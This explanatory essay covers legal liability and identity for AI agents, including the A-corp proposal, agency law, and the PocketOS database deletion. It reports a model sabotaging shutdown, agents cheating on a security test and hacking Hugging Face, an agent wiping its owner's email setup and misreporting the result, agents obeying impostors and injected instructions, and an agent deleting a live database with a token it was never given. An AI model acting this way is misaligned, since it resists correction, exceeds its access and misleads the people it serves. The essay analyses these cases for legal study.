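Arbel and colleagues separate two problems of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to a person or company, so that a victim knows whom to sue. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, which they define as a group of AI systems that pursue the same goals. Without thick identity, a penalty may fall on something that had no part in the decision.

They give six reasons why thick identity is difficult. A swarm of copies might be one agent or many. Models from different companies can work together so closely that they behave as one. An agent's model, instructions and memory can change piece by piece until nothing of the original remains. Some agents exist only for the length of a task. A copy may inherit only the model, or also its instructions and memories. And since nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, investigators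 have to infer them from behaviour.

In an experiment by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their prompt warned that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern to their copies. That would matter for collective sanctions, because deleting one copy might deter little as long as others survive. However, the models may simply have reacted to more dramatic wording.

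Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and a public register would record its owners. Its managing agent would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permits to other agents. Anyone dealing with those agents could check the permits without knowing which copy of which model was acting.

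Suppose the firm puts 60,000 into an A-corp and gives the supervising agent its main key. The supervising agent issues the worker agent a permit to delete at most 100 records. When the worker agent tries to delete 40,000, the database host checks the permit and rejects the request. This containment would have saved the records.

If the permit had no limit, the A-corp would owe the client the full 100,000. It could not argue that the worker agent had exceeded its role, because the law would treat anything done under the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own act. But the A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had put in, so the client would receive 60,000. To get the other 40,000, the client would have to show that the firm itself was negligent, or persuade a court to set aside the owners' limited liability, perhaps because the firm had given the A-corp too little money.

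An A-corp also works as a collective sanction, since every agent in it loses resources when one causes harm. Arbel and colleagues expect its managing agents to respond by auditing the others and giving power only to agents that share their goals. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the survivors would behave like coherent agents that respond to the law. As with other penalties, the threat of losing resources does little by itself to prevent honest mistakes, and bankruptcy removes a careless A-corp only after it has harmed someone.

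The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch raises a more basic objection in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), where he finds that AI largely fits traditional liability rules. He also thought the case for making agents legal persons was weak because they were quite limited and needed constant human consultation. Arbel and colleagues call that description of agents dated, and agents have become more independent since. But independence alone does not justify a new legal person. If the firm could have prevented the deletion, the client can sue the firm.

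Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would have known owners and assets that courts could seize. An owner could still withdraw the money before a claim arrived. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all the assets as dividends, but they raise this as a problem for the AI's incentives.

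Arbel and colleagues would make registration compulsory, require businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, and perhaps make those that fail to check jointly liable for the harm. They also suggest a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. It would spare small shops but miss many ordinary business tasks, such as tidying a customer database.

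### Control and the gap for model developers

*Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, compares AI agents with people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. The principal, the person they act for, knows less than the agent and cannot foresee every decision, and the agent may serve someone else's interests. Delegation to subagents makes each problem worse. The client's request to clear out duplicates left the firm's authority unclear, because it did not specify which records counted as duplicates or how many the firm could delete without asking.

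Kolt finds that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties work poorly on AI agents. Incentives address a lack of motivation, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. People also cannot monitor agents fast enough when the agents work at superhuman speed.

If agency law is applied too simply, an operator could reduce its liability by exercising less control over its agent, because a principal is usually more likely to be liable when it controls its agent closely. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, judging this partly by who had information about the agent, such as safety test results. But unless the law treated missing tests as negligence, a developer that ran thorough tests would then look more responsible than one that ran none. Arlen's supervisors face a similar problem, because they are worse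 off if they check.

Kolt sees a similar danger in legally holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones. Large developers might then stop building specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money for safety.

The developer of the underlying model is often the hardest party to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, December 2026) points to essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Such a gap can arise in the running example because the client has no contract with the developer, which never saw the plan and can blame the firm's instructions. Even if the model was prone to reckless deletions, the client would have to prove it, and the lost records may count as purely financial harm.

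An article in Lawfare argues that developers are generally in the best position to make agents safe, through their choices about training and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. This argument is convincing for faults that affect every user, but less so for the deleted records, because the developer could not see that the backup had failed or that the worker agent had excessive access.

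In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) wants changes to the law that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do. In earlier work, he proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, since no company could pay for the catastrophe itself.

Others think that better use of existing law would close much of the gap. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford paper's argument that an AI system's autonomy should not by itself leave a harm without a responsible party. This approach works when the victim can identify a developer, operator or user who did something wrong, but not when everyone took reasonable care or nobody can find the wrongdoer.

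*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to borrow from medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them. A chatbot with a known owner is like a Pomeranian, and a system that controls a vehicle is like a pit bull. A freely copied, low-risk model is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf.

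Farrar cites a July 2026 incident as an example of something close to a wolf. OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and hacked into the platform Hugging Face. But everyone knew whose agents they were, so the case looks more like a pit bull that slipped its lead. OpenAI still owned the agents after losing control of them, and that loss of control is a reason to examine its precautions.

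### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases in detail.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup, which cut off its owner's access to email through Ash. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server.

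Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault. The candidates are the stranger who made the request, the agent Ash, the owner who had not restricted who could give it orders, the developers of the software that let it run any command, and the company that trained the model. An owner who lets strangers give orders to an agent that can run any command looks negligent, but many owners would not realise that their agent obeyed strangers. The software's developers could have made the agent obey only its owner by default. The stranger asked Ash to delete only one email, so it would be harsh to hold her responsible for what else it did.

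Another agent accepted orders from someone who had changed their display name to match its owner's. It had detected the trick in an existing conversation but missed it in a new private channel. Anyone relying on a log that recorded only display names would have blamed the owner.

In a third case, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules kept in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added instructions to it. The agent then tried to get other agents to shut down and shared the document with them. If one of those agents had caused harm, its log would have recorded that it followed a peer's advice, but nothing about the researcher who wrote the rules. Putting all the agents on probation would have been reasonable as containment, but it would have penalised their owners for what an outsider did.

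The researchers chose these cases to show what can go wrong, so the cases are not evidence of how often it does. Nobody faced a sanction or a lawsuit. The cases are still evidence against blaming a single culprit, because several people could have prevented each harm and some of them did not know they had any influence over it.

### Who paid for the PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent caused real harm by deleting PocketOS's database. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when its login details failed. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent decided by itself to fix this by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database.

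The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, that PocketOS had created for routine work on its web domains. Crane wrote in a post, copied on Readwise, that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete live data. The cloud host, Railway, kept the ordinary backups on the same volume as the live data, so they were lost too. The newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

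Railway already had a safeguard against this. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, explains that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. He acknowledges that the agent used the programming interface.

Railway had also kept separate disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane wrote that he had notified Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the delay before the right people at Railway acted. A contract requiring a quick response to lost data might have prevented more of that harm than any penalty on the agent.

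Much of the harm fell on car rental companies that had no part in the decision, while the agent lost nothing. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the companies had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. PocketOS lost working time and probably some of its customers' trust. Railway had to do the recovery work and faced public criticism, since Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views.

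Railway made the clearest change. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours, and linked the change to the incident. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, read Railway's explanation as an admission of some fault. Cooper patched the interface, although he described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token.

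Bad publicity may have sped up the change, though Cooper said Railway was already developing most of the improvements. Crane called for confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself, but he remained enthusiastic about AI and planned to keep using it daily.

By Kolt's test, it was sensible to hold Railway responsible, because it could have prevented the loss with a delay it already offered elsewhere, and it had the means to restore the data. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company. Cursor's maker could have stopped its agent from using a token that nobody had given it for the task. If one company had been made to bear the whole cost, the others would have had less reason to fix their part, unless that company could recover shares of the cost from them.

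### When the nearest person takes the blame

Some critics blamed Crane for leaving the token where an agent could find it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

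One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when in fact it had stuck open. Official accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the light had misled them. Someone who trusted Ash's report that the secret was gone would have been in a similar position.

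Crane only partly fits Elish's description. He did not choose the deletion, and he says he did not know what the token allowed, but he ran the company and could have arranged a recent backup elsewhere. An employee who clicked to approve the agent's task, with no say over tokens or backups, would fit much better.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows that criminal liability and compensation can fall on different parties. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised Vasquez, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against inattention when a car does most of the driving. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years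 of supervised probation.

Experiments suggest that this is a common reaction. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a car shared control. People mainly blamed whichever had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the human more. Hypothetical car crashes are very different from errors in office software, and blame in a survey is not a penalty. But if the same holds for AI agents, a supervisor who overlooks an agent's error can expect more than an equal share of the blame.

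Lawmakers can instead shift liability away from the human operator. The European think tank interface points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car can drive itself well enough. A similar rule for AI agents could protect employees who approve an agent's plans unless they had the information, time and power to stop a bad one. An employee who has to approve 300 plans in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If one of those plans deletes a database, whoever set the quota deserves more of the blame than the employee who approved the plan.
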